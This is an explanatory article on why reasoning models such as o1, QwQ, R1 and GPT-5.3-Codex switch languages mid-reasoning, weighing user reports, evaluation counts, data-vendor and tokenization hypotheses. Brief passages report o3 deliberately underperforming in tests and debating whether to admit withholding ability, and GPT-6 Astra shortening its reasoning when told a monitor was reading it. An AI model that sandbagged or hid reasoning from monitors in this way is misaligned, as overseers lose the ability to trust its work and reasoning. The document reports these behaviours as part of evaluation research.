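These results conflict less than they seem to. Lalit ran the test before the developer added the troublesome PDFs to the shared files, and may have used a different version of 2.5 Flash. The fault was also intermittent. The developer said it took two or three attempts to reproduce, which suggests that a third to a half of runs failed. At those rates, five runs in a row would all be in English 3 to 13 percent of the time. The developer's five clean runs are therefore fair evidence that the preview of 2.5 Flash failed less often, but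 they don't show that it never failed.

The developer's description also changed with more testing. The developer first wrote that the wrong language was "always Spanish", and later that a particular PDF triggered the fault every time. By the end of the thread, the wrong language was Spanish or Italian, some responses mixed languages, and some were correctly in English. Most users who post about a switch have seen it only a few times, and their claims of "always" and "never" deserve the same caution.

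| Gemini model | Reported switch | Trace or answer | Reply from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 version | English to German or French | Unclear | None identifiable |
| exp-1206, and 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 version | English or Arabic to Bengali or Thai | Answer | None identifiable |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, September 2025 preview | English to Spanish or Italian | Answer | Apparently, with an attempt to reproduce it |

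Only the December 2024 report might be about a reasoning trace. The other two show that Gemini models could change language with no visible reasoning, or with reasoning turned off. Long chains of thought therefore can't explain every case, at least for Gemini. None of the three users mentioned Chinese.

### The Bengali phrase in o3-pro

A Hacker News thread of June 2025 asked why OpenAI's reasoning "now shows non-English thoughts". The full thread, which the site frontpage reproduces, is about o3-pro. The person who started it had seen "and customizing for low difficulty" in the model's thought process, followed by a Bengali phrase meaning "working!". Best of AI's *Ask HN* (2025), an aggregator's summary, dates the thread to 13 June and wrongly describes its subject as Google's models. Google came up only because the poster remembered Gemini inserting Hindi and Bengali words, and linked to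 a Reddit post about "Bard", the name of Google's chatbot until February 2024. If the Reddit post is that old, Google's chatbot was switching languages before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

One commenter blamed the summarizer. Another guessed that OpenAI had relaxed its filtering of the summaries, which would let through more foreign words from the reasoning trace. The example is consistent with either explanation. If o3-pro's display translated the reasoning into the user's language, as o3-mini's did, the translation failed in this case.

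The phrase also fits its sentence poorly, since "Working!" might be a remark on progress but doesn't continue the thought about low difficulty. One line isn't enough to tell whether the model replaced an English word or produced a stray one. A third commenter reported seeing Russian and Chinese as well but gave no examples.

### Apollo Research's count for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, provides much better evidence. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, for deception and sabotage. Apollo had also tested o1 for these, but this time it could report on the words in the reasoning itself. It found that the model "often includes non-English words in its reasoning" and measured the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Apollo's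 percentages.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Number in a trace of 10,000 tokens | GPT-5.3-Codex's share compared with this model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 | About 34 times as high |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 | About 46 times as high |

(OpenAI didn't explain the name Robin Alpha, which presumably refers to a test version of GPT-5.2.)

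A share of 0.55 percent is about one token in 180. If the words were Chinese and took one or two tokens each, a 10,000-token trace would contain between 28 and 55 of them among several thousand English words. OpenAI did not say which languages the words were in, so the figure is not evidence that the model favoured Chinese.

Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English sentences. A forum commenter found the same pattern in DeepSeek's preview model, while another remembered o1 switching languages for whole paragraphs. The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Looping may make switching more likely, or some other fault may cause both, but OpenAI did not give a cause.

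A month later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), Apollo reported "multilingual reasoning anomalies" in 0.5 percent of GPT-5.4's samples, down from 29.5 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures aren't comparable to the earlier 0.55 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a share of tokens, not samples.

The two figures for GPT-5.3-Codex together suggest that few traces are close to the average of 55 tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 traces have 10,000 tokens each. Seventy contain no foreign script, 25 contain 20 foreign tokens each, and five are stuck in loops and contain 1,000 each. That makes 5,500 foreign tokens in a million, or 0.55 percent, and 30 percent of the traces are affected, but the five looping traces contain 91 percent of the foreign tokens. The real distribution could be much more even. OpenAI didn't publish it or define an "anomaly".

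Apollo's count leaves out languages in Latin script, such as Spanish. It may also include Greek letters in formulas, which aren't language switches, and OpenAI didn't say whether Apollo excluded them. A few Greek letters could make up much of GPT-5's 1.6 tokens in 10,000, but they are unlikely to account for GPT-5.3-Codex's 55 unless its tasks involved far more mathematics.

Apollo's samples also don't represent ordinary programming work, because Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage. This makes the 29.5 percent hard to compare with the 0.6 percent of QwQ's responses to English mathematics problems in which Li and colleagues found a switch. Still, the two figures suggest that switching isn't peculiar to Chinese models.

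The amount of foreign script rose and fell between models. GPT-5, from August 2025, and the version of GPT-5.2 that Apollo tested had very little in their reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex had far more, and GPT-5.4 had little again. Something specific to GPT-5.3-Codex's training or data explains this pattern more naturally than anything that grows with each generation of models. The figures can't be used to estimate how often o1 switched, because Apollo had no access to o1's raw traces and o1 came out 14 months before GPT-5.3-Codex.

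### Strange English in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3 became known for a different oddity, using ordinary English words where they made little or no sense. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects examples from tests in which o3 had a reason to underperform on purpose. A mild example is "watchers", which o3 used for people who might be checking on it. The word is easy enough to follow, and one commenter saw nothing odd in it. Other passages are hard to follow, such as a long run that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and repeats "overshadow", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times.

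In another example, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" in the same way, and then wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back". It then returned to the task and worked out, in normal English, whether it had to admit that it had withheld its ability.

Every word is English, so this isn't language switching. By contrast, the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning stood out but often had a clear meaning.

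Language switching and strange reasoning may still be related. 1a3orn listed six possible causes of strange reasoning, which can overlap. One is that a model first alternates between languages as a bilingual person does, then switches more and more often because this helps it reach correct answers, and ends up with its own mixed language. In OpenAI's figures, foreign words instead became much rarer between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

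In other hypotheses on the list, the odd words contribute less to the reasoning. They may be an accidental habit that training strengthened because it happened to occur in successful attempts. Or they may fill the recent text with something irrelevant, so that the model stops repeating an unsuccessful line of reasoning. 1a3orn proposed testing this by removing the words. Their removal should greatly reduce o3's performance if it was thinking in a new language, but have little or no effect if the words were only a habit. The same test would work for Chinese words in an English trace.

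Jozdien, who was finishing a paper on unreadable reasoning, wrote in the comments that R1 and xAI's Grok 4 also produced strange traces, and that QwQ did so to a lesser extent. As far as Jozdien knew, Anthropic's models did not. "Strange" here covers any text that is hard to read, so the comment doesn't show that Grok switches languages.

### Many-script gibberish in Cursor

In March 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, posted a bug report titled *Auto mode thinking output becomes mixed-language garbled text*. The report quotes a line that begins with the Indonesian word for "part" and also contains fragments of Chinese, English, Hindi and Russian. These include the Chinese for "teacup" and "mother", the end of a Russian noun, and the English word "volcanoes". One stretch of Chinese is grammatical and means "he feels that this is a", but the next word is "Foods-model".

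The text wouldn't make an argument even if translated, so it is a breakdown and not a language switch. It also can't be attributed to any developer, because Cursor chooses the model in Auto mode and the user didn't know which one had written the text. The forum merged a post from the thread into an existing topic about English output that kept repeating the word "natural", so other users were also getting degenerate text.

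If a fault in the model, its settings or the servers makes the choice of token close to random, the model will produce gibberish like this in many scripts, even if it isn't inclined to switch languages. Such a trace would have a very high count of non-Latin characters, and a few such traces in a sample could make a model look as if it switched languages often. The count doesn't mean much until someone has read or translated the text.

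### Foreign text that the user's settings explain

One report about Anthropic's Claude was a false alarm. A user received a reply with a postscript in Chinese, and the user's own settings turned out to explain it. It was a change of language in the answer, and the model was not responsible for it. (Real faults of this kind do occur in Claude models, since Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian.)

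People can easily forget what they have told a chatbot, or not realise that it matters. In the Hacker News thread about o3-pro, a person learning Spanish described starting every ChatGPT conversation with "Hola" and mixing some Spanish into English messages. ChatGPT then titled all the conversations in Spanish, and many of its replies were about three-quarters English, with Spanish at the beginning and end. This user knew the reason, but another, a native Spanish speaker who usually wrote to Gemini in English and found Spanish in some of its answers, could only guess whether it came from earlier conversations, the Google profile, the user's location, or traces of Spanish in the user's English.

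A report is stronger evidence if it rules out these influences. The simplest check is to repeat the question in a new account, or through the API, with no custom instructions or saved history. Rishab Jain's post about o1 pro ruled out Chinese in the conversation but didn't mention settings or earlier chats. The other January posts quoted in the press ruled out none of these.

### The position in late 2026

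The clearest published evidence on OpenAI's models is that switching was common in GPT-5.3-Codex and rare in GPT-5.4, the next release Apollo examined. There is less evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses falsified data and signs that the model knew it was being tested in its account of Apollo's tests, but doesn't mention foreign words. Apollo had commented on foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, so it would probably have mentioned a rate near 29.5 percent. But it had only three days for the evaluation, could see the reasoning for only two of them, and might not have thought a rate as low as GPT-5.4's was worth reporting.

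Apollo's access to reasoning also varies by model. It compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's because it hadn't been able to read the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside groups need such access to count how often OpenAI's models switch languages.

Astra also relies less on its trace than earlier models did. OpenAI found that it could complete many more tasks without written reasoning, and that it sometimes wrote much shorter traces when told that a monitor was reading them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) contrasted this with models that write their ideas down in English, and raised the prospect of "neuralese", a denser form of reasoning that people can't read. Neuralese would not be language switching, because it involves no human language. But a model that writes less has fewer chances to switch languages, so a fall in the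 number of affected traces could mean only that traces had become shorter. Measuring switched text as a share of tokens would correct for length, but would still miss any reasoning that the model never wrote down.

Google and Anthropic now show only summaries of their models' thinking, so complaints about Gemini or Claude switching languages could decline even if the models switch as often as before. Outsiders can still count the switches in open-weight models such as R1 and QwQ.

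## Did data from Chinese vendors or Chinese open datasets cause it?

In a post on 9 January 2025, Ted Xiao suggested a cause for models switching to Chinese. Xiao wrote that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get "PhD-level reasoning data for science, math, and coding" from data vendors, outside companies that supply examples or ratings written by people, and that many of these vendors are in China because of the cost and availability of experts. According to TechCrunch's article, which Slashdot excerpted, Xiao called o1's switching an example of "Chinese linguistic influence on reasoning". In the quoted text, Xiao names no vendor and gives no evidence. Xiao worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor of both companies, and could have known the market for such data well without knowing what data OpenAI used to train o1.

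The next day, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested a variant in a post that TechSpot reproduced, asking whether the cause might be that closed-source developers use open-source AI, including open datasets, a field that Chinese producers then dominated. TechCrunch made the suggestion sound firmer, writing that Delangue and others had "alluded to the fact" that models like o1 learn from datasets with a lot of Chinese characters. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this was true. Gizmodo likewise called large amounts of Chinese training data the "obvious answer".

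### What would have to be true

Xiao is right about o1 only if OpenAI bought reasoning examples from vendors in China, some of those examples contained Chinese, and OpenAI used them to teach o1 how to reason. Supervised fine-tuning would pass on the language of the examples. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a purchased problem supplies only a question and a correct answer, so a problem that a physicist in Beijing wrote in English would not bring Chinese into the trace.

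Even reasoning examples in Chinese wouldn't necessarily teach a model to switch languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 examples, of which 5,000 contain Chinese reasoning and the rest are entirely in English. If all 5,000 answer Chinese questions, the model learns to reason in Chinese only when asked in Chinese. If 500 of them answer English questions instead, then 500 of the 95,500 English questions have Chinese reasoning. A model that copied this pattern exactly would reason in Chinese for about one English question in 190.

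The Reddit user, however, described a switch "halfway through". A model could learn to do that by imitation only if its training examples also changed language midway, perhaps because an expert drafted part of a solution in Chinese and forgot to translate it. A few lines of code can find Chinese characters in English text, so a careful buyer should catch most such examples. But developers sometimes miss faults in their data, as Anthropic did with the training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

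Xiao may have meant something subtler. English written by Chinese speakers could have features that a model associates with Chinese text, which would make Chinese tokens slightly more likely later in the trace. The purchased examples could then cause the switching even if they were entirely in English, and searching them for Chinese characters would find nothing. This is a conjecture, and none of the people quoted in the coverage had tested it.

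Delangue's version requires the same steps, except that the developer downloads the examples instead of buying them. It also requires the open datasets to contain Chinese, which they may not, since a Chinese team can publish a dataset entirely in English.

A user reported seeing Chinese in o1-preview "all the time". That model, at least, can't have learned to switch languages from a dataset of traces from QwQ or DeepSeek's preview model, the most obvious source, because both came out in November 2024, two months after o1-preview. It could still have learned to from older collections of problems and solutions. OpenAI's outline of o1's training data includes public data and proprietary data from partnerships, which is consistent with Delangue's explanation and Xiao's but confirms neither.

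### Did the switches match the purchased data?

Chinese experts' writing could explain o1's switches into Chinese, but not the switches into French and Japanese that users reported, or into Persian, which TechCrunch mentioned. The experts who said o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi or Thai were making this argument against Xiao. It doesn't depend on the languages being equally common, because a few real switches into French are enough to show that Chinese data wasn't the only cause. Whatever caused those switches could also have caused the ones into Chinese.

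A defender of Xiao could reply that vendors hire people in many countries, and that each group leaves some of its own language in the data. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) compares how American and Chinese companies organise data annotation, which means labelling and checking training data by hand. The research it reviews on American and European companies covers workers in India, Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa. If annotators' languages carried over into reasoning traces, Hindi and Spanish should have appeared in o1's reasoning at least as readily as Chinese, but none of the users quoted in the coverage reported either. This test is weak because people who write expert solutions may live in different places from people who label images, and English speakers notice Chinese more easily than Spanish.

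If data from the vendors Xiao described caused the switching, it should have been most common in science, mathematics and coding, the subjects that data covered. TechSpot described o1 switching on everything from counting to complex problems, but nobody had counted the switches by subject. The evidence from other models doesn't show much of a pattern either. DeepSeek's preview model used Chinese words while reasoning about its identity and abilities, which is none of those subjects. QwQ rarely switched on the English mathematics problems that Li and colleagues gave it.

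Even if o1 did switch more often in mathematics, longer traces could be the reason. A fair test would compare its rate of switching per token in mathematics with its rate in a subject that OpenAI hadn't bought data for. Only OpenAI could run this test, since nobody else knows which data it bought.

### QwQ's unnatural Chinese

Experts in China would mostly be native speakers, so a model that learned Chinese reasoning from them should write natural Chinese, but QwQ didn't always do so. In an online discussion of the model, a commenter who had worked in Chinese academia called its wording "extremely weird". QwQ wrote 等待一下 where a native speaker would write 等一下, the everyday phrase for "wait a moment". The verb 等待 is more formal, so QwQ's phrase looks like a word-for-word translation of the English "wait", which reasoning models often write when they stop to check a step. The commenter also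 noticed that QwQ wrote 所以 ("so") where 因此 ("therefore") might be expected, but this is weaker evidence because 所以 is ordinary Chinese too.

The commenter thought Qwen might have trained QwQ on English reasoning machine-translated into Chinese. Someone else in the discussion saw no reason for Qwen to do this, because Chinese models were already good enough to work from Chinese versions of the problems and translation could introduce errors. Qwen could also have trained QwQ on English traces alone, because a multilingual model can carry a style of reasoning from one language to another. The odd phrases might then come from QwQ imitating the English too literally.

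The commenter who raised the idea ended up about 50-50 on whether the training data contained large amounts of machine-translated text. This estimate was partly based on a gut feeling that people in Chinese academia would be likely to run a dataset through Google Translate. The commenter had also searched briefly for Chinese reasoning datasets and found few compared with English, and one of the first results had been machine-translated from English.

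The commenter planned to check whether QwQ's tokenizer stored any of the unnatural phrases as single tokens, but didn't expect to find them. Not finding them would mean little, because developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining, well before they add reasoning examples. A more informative test would be to train a multilingual model on English traces only and then give it problems in Chinese. If that model also wrote 等待一下, the phrase would not be evidence of translation.

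On either account, QwQ's style of reasoning came from English. This counts against the idea that models reason in Chinese because Chinese experts showed them how. Qwen could have hired such experts more easily than OpenAI could, yet its model still wrote Chinese that read like English.

The argument doesn't apply to o1. The same commenter vaguely remembered better Chinese grammar in o1's reasoning but had trouble finding examples, and the summarizer may have written any Chinese that ChatGPT users saw. Natural Chinese in o1's traces would be consistent with Xiao's explanation, but equally consistent with o1 having learned Chinese from web pages in pretraining.

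### Who supplied reasoning data in 2024?

The suppliers that journalists have linked to OpenAI are mostly American. In August 2024, Semafor's *Inside Turing, the company gathering human data for every major AI company* described one whose work closely resembles what Xiao had in mind. Turing, a staffing company, began supplying OpenAI with programming examples after a meeting in early 2022, and later worked for nearly every major model developer. To improve a model in a particular subject, Turing hired hundreds of experts to write series of questions and answers. A chemist might ask about a molecule, write the answer, and continue with follow-up questions for ten or so rounds. Semafor compared the results to inner monologues. It didn't report where the experts lived, so some may have lived in China even though Turing is American.

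OpenAI also paid experts to answer questions it had written itself. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reported that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for PhD-level answers in medicine, law, physics and other subjects, and that each question took about two hours. At roughly $200 an answer, OpenAI doesn't seem to have been looking for the cheapest labour, which counts a little against the cost part of Xiao's argument. But this work may not have gone into o1. One of the questions asks about laboratory methods "available before August 2024", so OpenAI probably wrote it around that month or later, and o1-preview came out in September.

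In June 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Scale AI, a large American vendor, had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had decided that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI increasingly relied on newer vendors such as Mercor, which is also American. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of Surge AI, a San Francisco vendor that had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024.

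None of these accounts mentions a vendor in China. That is some evidence against Xiao's claim of "many" such vendors, but OpenAI had little reason to publicise a Chinese supplier, and reporters who cover American start-ups could easily have missed one.

The best public support for Xiao comes from a Chinese vendor's reports to its investors. Speechocean (海天瑞声), a listed company in Beijing, sells ready-made and custom datasets. In its report for the first quarter of 2024, 海天瑞声 (2024) said it had supplied several leading developers of large models, in China and abroad, with data or services for pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. In its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the company added that it had built chain-of-thought datasets with detailed notes on each reasoning step.

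At least one vendor in China was therefore selling training data to foreign developers of large models, and during 2024 it was also making data of the type Xiao described. It isn't publicly known whether any foreign developer bought the reasoning data. The client lists in the two reports include Microsoft, Amazon and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, though the lists give only examples.

The annual report also shows that this business was small. Of Speechocean's 1,716 ready-made datasets, 1,179 were for speech. Its revenue from outside mainland China was 114 million yuan, or about $16 million, while Surge AI's revenue was about 75 times that. Speechocean worked in more than 205 languages and dialects, so a foreign customer could have bought data with no Chinese in it.

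Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence against Xiao's claim. They concluded that American and Chinese AI companies rely on largely separate annotation industries. Their account of China draws on 192 interviews and visits to 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024. Informants at major Chinese AI companies told them that regulation had created "double walls", which kept foreign data from entering China and Chinese data from leaving. One large annotation centre, which served Tencent, ByteDance, Didi and Huawei, chose people for mathematics tasks by their national exam grades. However, most annotators at the sites were middle-aged women, people with disabilities or vocational school interns, rather than people with doctorates.

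However, Wu and colleagues studied mass annotation, so they could have missed a smaller trade in expert solutions. Their fieldwork also ended about eight months before o1-preview came out, and the barriers may have eased by then. 海天瑞声 told investors that new rules in 2024 had made sending data abroad simpler. Its revenue from outside the mainland rose by almost 90 percent that year, mostly because of demand for speech and other multimedia data.

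By 2026, the six largest Chinese developers were spending roughly $500 million a year on American data vendors, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which cited Forbes. The figure is an estimate by two people in the business. Such spending would be surprising if China had been the natural place to buy expert data in 2024. But the market had grown and changed quickly, so this is only weak evidence about where OpenAI was buying data when it trained o1.

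### Unconfirmed for o1, and not needed elsewhere

No public evidence shows whether OpenAI trained o1 on reasoning examples from China. Xiao's explanation is unconfirmed for o1, and what is known about OpenAI's suppliers makes it look less likely than it may have seemed in January 2025. OpenAI could test it by counting the Chinese passages in o1's fine-tuning examples, then retraining the model without them and checking whether the switching stopped.

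Data from Chinese vendors or Chinese open datasets doesn't explain language switching in general, because DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched languages without having learned from any human-written reasoning examples. A model can therefore mix Chinese into an English trace even if its developer never bought or downloaded Chinese reasoning data.

R1-Zero is weaker evidence against the broader idea that Chinese text in the training data is responsible, because its pretraining data included a lot of Chinese. But almost any large model gets some Chinese from web pretraining, whoever its data vendors are, and those models' English answers mostly stay in English.

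## Did models switch because Chinese takes fewer tokens?

Rohan Paul, an AI engineer whom Gizmodo quoted in January 2025, thought o1 might be switching because certain languages offer "tokenization efficiencies", meaning they express the same thing in fewer tokens. He also mentioned "easier mappings for specific problem types", a separate explanation about how well a language suits a problem.

In a 13 January post that TechSpot reproduced, Tiezhen Wang, a software engineer at Hugging Face, described preferring to do sums in Chinese because each digit's name is one syllable, which makes the working quick. This sounds like the token argument, but Wang was describing a bilingual person's habits and didn't mention tokens in the quoted text.

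A model picks each token by its probability, and nothing in that process favours a short trace. Token savings could therefore cause switching only if training makes shorter traces more likely and the text in the other language takes fewer tokens than the English it replaces.

### Syllables, characters and tokens

Even for people, the saving in syllables is small. Every Chinese digit has one syllable, but so does every English digit except "zero" and "seven". The gap is wider for longer numbers such as 77, which takes five syllables in English and three in Chinese. But models don't pronounce numbers, and they usually write 77 in numerals, which take the same number of tokens in a Chinese sentence as in an English one.

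OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists how many tokens a short greeting takes in 20 languages, with an older tokenizer and with the one introduced with GPT-4o. According to a copy of OpenAI's tokenizer library hosted by GeneNetwork, a genetics project, GPT-4 uses the older tokenizer, and GPT-4o and o1 use the newer one. The table's token counts are OpenAI's, and its other columns come from counts of the text in the published greetings.

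| Version of the greeting | Characters, with spaces and punctuation | Syllables, leaving out "GPT-4o" | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, newer tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 19 | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 34 | 24 |

The Chinese greeting has fewer than half as many characters as the English one but more syllables. It used 26 percent more tokens than the English greeting with the older tokenizer and the same number with the newer one. The sentences were the same in both counts, so the number of characters or syllables can't explain the change.

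### Where the price of a sentence comes from

The tokenizer changed, and a tokenizer learns its tokens from how often character sequences occur in a sample of text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, then counts again and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

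An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and most Chinese characters take three. If the tokenizer's training sample contains little Chinese, the bytes of many characters never fully merge, so each of those characters takes two or three tokens. If the sample contains a lot of Chinese, whole words and phrases become single tokens.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) tested how the training sample affects token counts by varying the share of French in it. Serval kept the vocabulary size and the amount of European Parliament text the same for every tokenizer. With no French in the sample, French sentences needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English equivalents. The ratio fell to 1.17 with 25 percent French and to about 0.75 with the most French. Whether one language takes more tokens than another therefore depends on the tokenizer.

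### Was Chinese cheaper for the models that switched?

One greeting is a small sample, but three other comparisons used longer texts. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Serval used about 2,000 news sentences. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 23 descriptions of programming tasks. The table shows how many tokens the Chinese version took for each token of the English version.

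| Tokenizer | Used by | Legal text (Câmara) | News (Serval) | Programming tasks (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older | GPT-4 | 1.70 | – | 1.15 |
| OpenAI, newer | GPT-4o, o1 | 1.13 | 1.26 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | – | 1.09 | – |
| Qwen | QwQ | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.84 | 0.95 | – |

The programming tasks probably give ratios closer to 1 because they contain code, which is the same in both versions. Mathematical reasoning contains many formulas, so the difference in token counts may also be smaller in real traces than in news or legal prose.

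For o1, both of the longer texts took more tokens in Chinese than in English, by 13 and 26 percent. The greeting took 24 tokens in English and more in most of the other languages that the coverage mentioned, with 26 in Japanese, 28 in French, 31 in Hindi and 32 in Persian. Russian took 23, but the Russian version leaves out the words "type of". If saving tokens determined o1's choice of language, it should have stayed in English.

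Paul's suggestion fits R1 better, because DeepSeek's tokenizer uses 5 to 16 percent fewer tokens for the same content in Chinese. For QwQ, the difference is small, and which language takes fewer tokens depends on the text.

The switches often went in the opposite direction from the one token counts would predict. QwQ switched in most of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems but hardly ever on the English versions. Chinese takes about as many tokens as English on its tokenizer, so token counts don't explain the difference. The Kagi user's complaint that R1 moved from Russian to English does fit, since Russian legal text takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as English on DeepSeek's tokenizer. But R1 was also trained on far more English than Russian, which would favour the same switch.

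GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning contained far more non-Latin script than GPT-5's, although the two models presumably share a tokenizer. Serval lists the newer OpenAI tokenizer for the whole GPT-5 family. If that includes GPT-5.3-Codex, the same text takes the same number of tokens in both models, so token counts can't explain the difference.

Even if the explanation is narrowed to switches on single words, the tokens saved would hardly affect training. For QwQ, using the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence saves one token, or 0.01 percent of a 10,000-token trace. Different attempts at the same problem commonly vary in length by far more than that.

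### Do models reason more briefly in other languages?

A tokenizer's token counts for different languages compare translations of the same text, but a model reasoning in Chinese doesn't have to translate what it would have written in English. In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) measured the length of the reasoning itself. They gave R1, QwQ and Qwen 3 mathematics problems, told them in English to reason in a named language and answer in English, and collected 16 responses to each problem. The table compares R1's results with Câmara's token counts for DeepSeek's tokenizer.

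| Language of R1's reasoning | Average tokens | Change from English | Tokens for the same legal text (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | – | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 3,009 | −21% | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 2,677 | −30% | 1.41 |
| Korean | 2,140 | −44% | 1.55 |
| Hindi | 3,521 | −8% | 2.97 |

R1 used fewer tokens in every language than in English, even in Hindi, which costs nearly three times as much for the same legal text. The tokenizer can't be the reason for that, so R1 must have written less. When Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the traces into English, the translations were still shorter than R1's original English reasoning. (GPT-4o could have condensed some passages as it translated them.)

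In one example from Qwen 3, the English reasoning was longer partly because the model kept checking its answer. Asked to simplify √242, it factored the number as 2 × 11² and reached 11√2 in both languages. It stopped there in Chinese, but in English it went on to square the result as a check, repeat the factoring with 11 first instead of 2, and write that it saw no mistakes.

Shorter reasoning is more efficient only if it works as well. On MATH500, the easiest of the four problem sets, R1 was equally accurate in English and Chinese, and its Chinese traces were 18 percent shorter. On the hardest set, R1 was less accurate in Chinese, so its shorter traces there may have left out useful reasoning.

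The results for QwQ are harder to trust. Its traces appear 21 percent shorter in Chinese, but it used Chinese only 80 percent of the time when told to. When told to use Spanish, it complied 6 percent of the time, and its traces appeared 88 percent shorter. These differences may largely reflect how the averages treat traces in the wrong language. R1 and Qwen 3 used Chinese almost every time they were told to, and Qwen 3's traces were 28 percent shorter.

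These findings make the token-count explanation more plausible than the price list does, at least for R1. A trace written entirely in Chinese tends to be shorter, so training that rewarded brevity might favour it. But by the same reasoning, models should also switch into Spanish and especially Korean, and users of R1 and QwQ complained about Chinese. The traces were also in one language because the researchers had asked for it, and a sentence or two of Chinese in an English trace wouldn't necessarily shorten the rest.

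A model can also save far more tokens by writing concisely than by changing languages. In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 reasoning traces rewritten in Classical Chinese, the very compact written language of premodern China. On a Chinese exam benchmark with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained model used an average of 458 tokens, compared with 2,902 for the original. They also trained a version on the same traces rewritten in concise modern Chinese, and its reasoning was even shorter. Most of the saving therefore came from concise writing, which is also possible in English.

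By 2026, programmers were commonly advised to use Chinese to save tokens. One YouTube video with over 2.6 million views claimed a 40 percent saving. Ren and colleagues gave three models 50 programming tasks in both languages and found no consistent saving. They reported 28 percent more reasoning tokens in Chinese for MiniMax-2.7 and 2 percent fewer for GLM-5. These two figures may be unreliable, because each model's prompt, output and reasoning tokens all changed by the same ratio to three digits, which is unlikely if the researchers measured the three separately. Their comparison of tokenizers doesn't depend on these figures.

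### Did training reward brevity?

R1-Zero is the best test of the token explanation because DeepSeek published its rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither depended on length, and R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. The model also began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over its work. Training that pushed hard for fewer tokens would probably have removed some of this extra text before it changed the language.

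The only limit on length was a cutoff, which DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens per attempt and later raised to 65,536. An attempt that reached the cutoff before giving its answer could earn no reward for correctness, so a more compact language could have helped the longest attempts. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the cutoff, which suggests that the old one had been cutting off useful work. But at Serval's ratio of 0.95, switching to Chinese would have fit only those attempts that needed between 32,768 and about 34,500 tokens in English under the original cutoff, and only if the whole trace was in Chinese. At Câmara's ratio of 0.84, the range extends to about 39,000.

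The training algorithm, GRPO, may also create pressure to use fewer tokens. It compares several attempts at the same question, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that it divides each attempt's effect by its length. This favours short correct attempts, since each token in a correct 1,000-token attempt gets twice the boost of each token in a correct 2,000-token one. Among wrong attempts it favours long ones, because each token gets a smaller penalty, and the paper argues that this may have contributed to R1-Zero's responses growing longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect on GRPO minor, since correct and wrong attempts roughly balance.

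So R1-Zero's training may have slightly favoured compact wording in some attempts, even though its traces grew longer overall. This effect is too weak to be a convincing cause of the switching.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it rewarded brevity when it trained o1, though it had a motive, since long traces are expensive to produce. But with o1's tokenizer, a reward for using fewer tokens would have favoured English over Chinese. So token savings can't explain o1's switching, with or without such a reward, unless o1 reasoned much more concisely in Chinese. R1 did, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure whether o1 did too.

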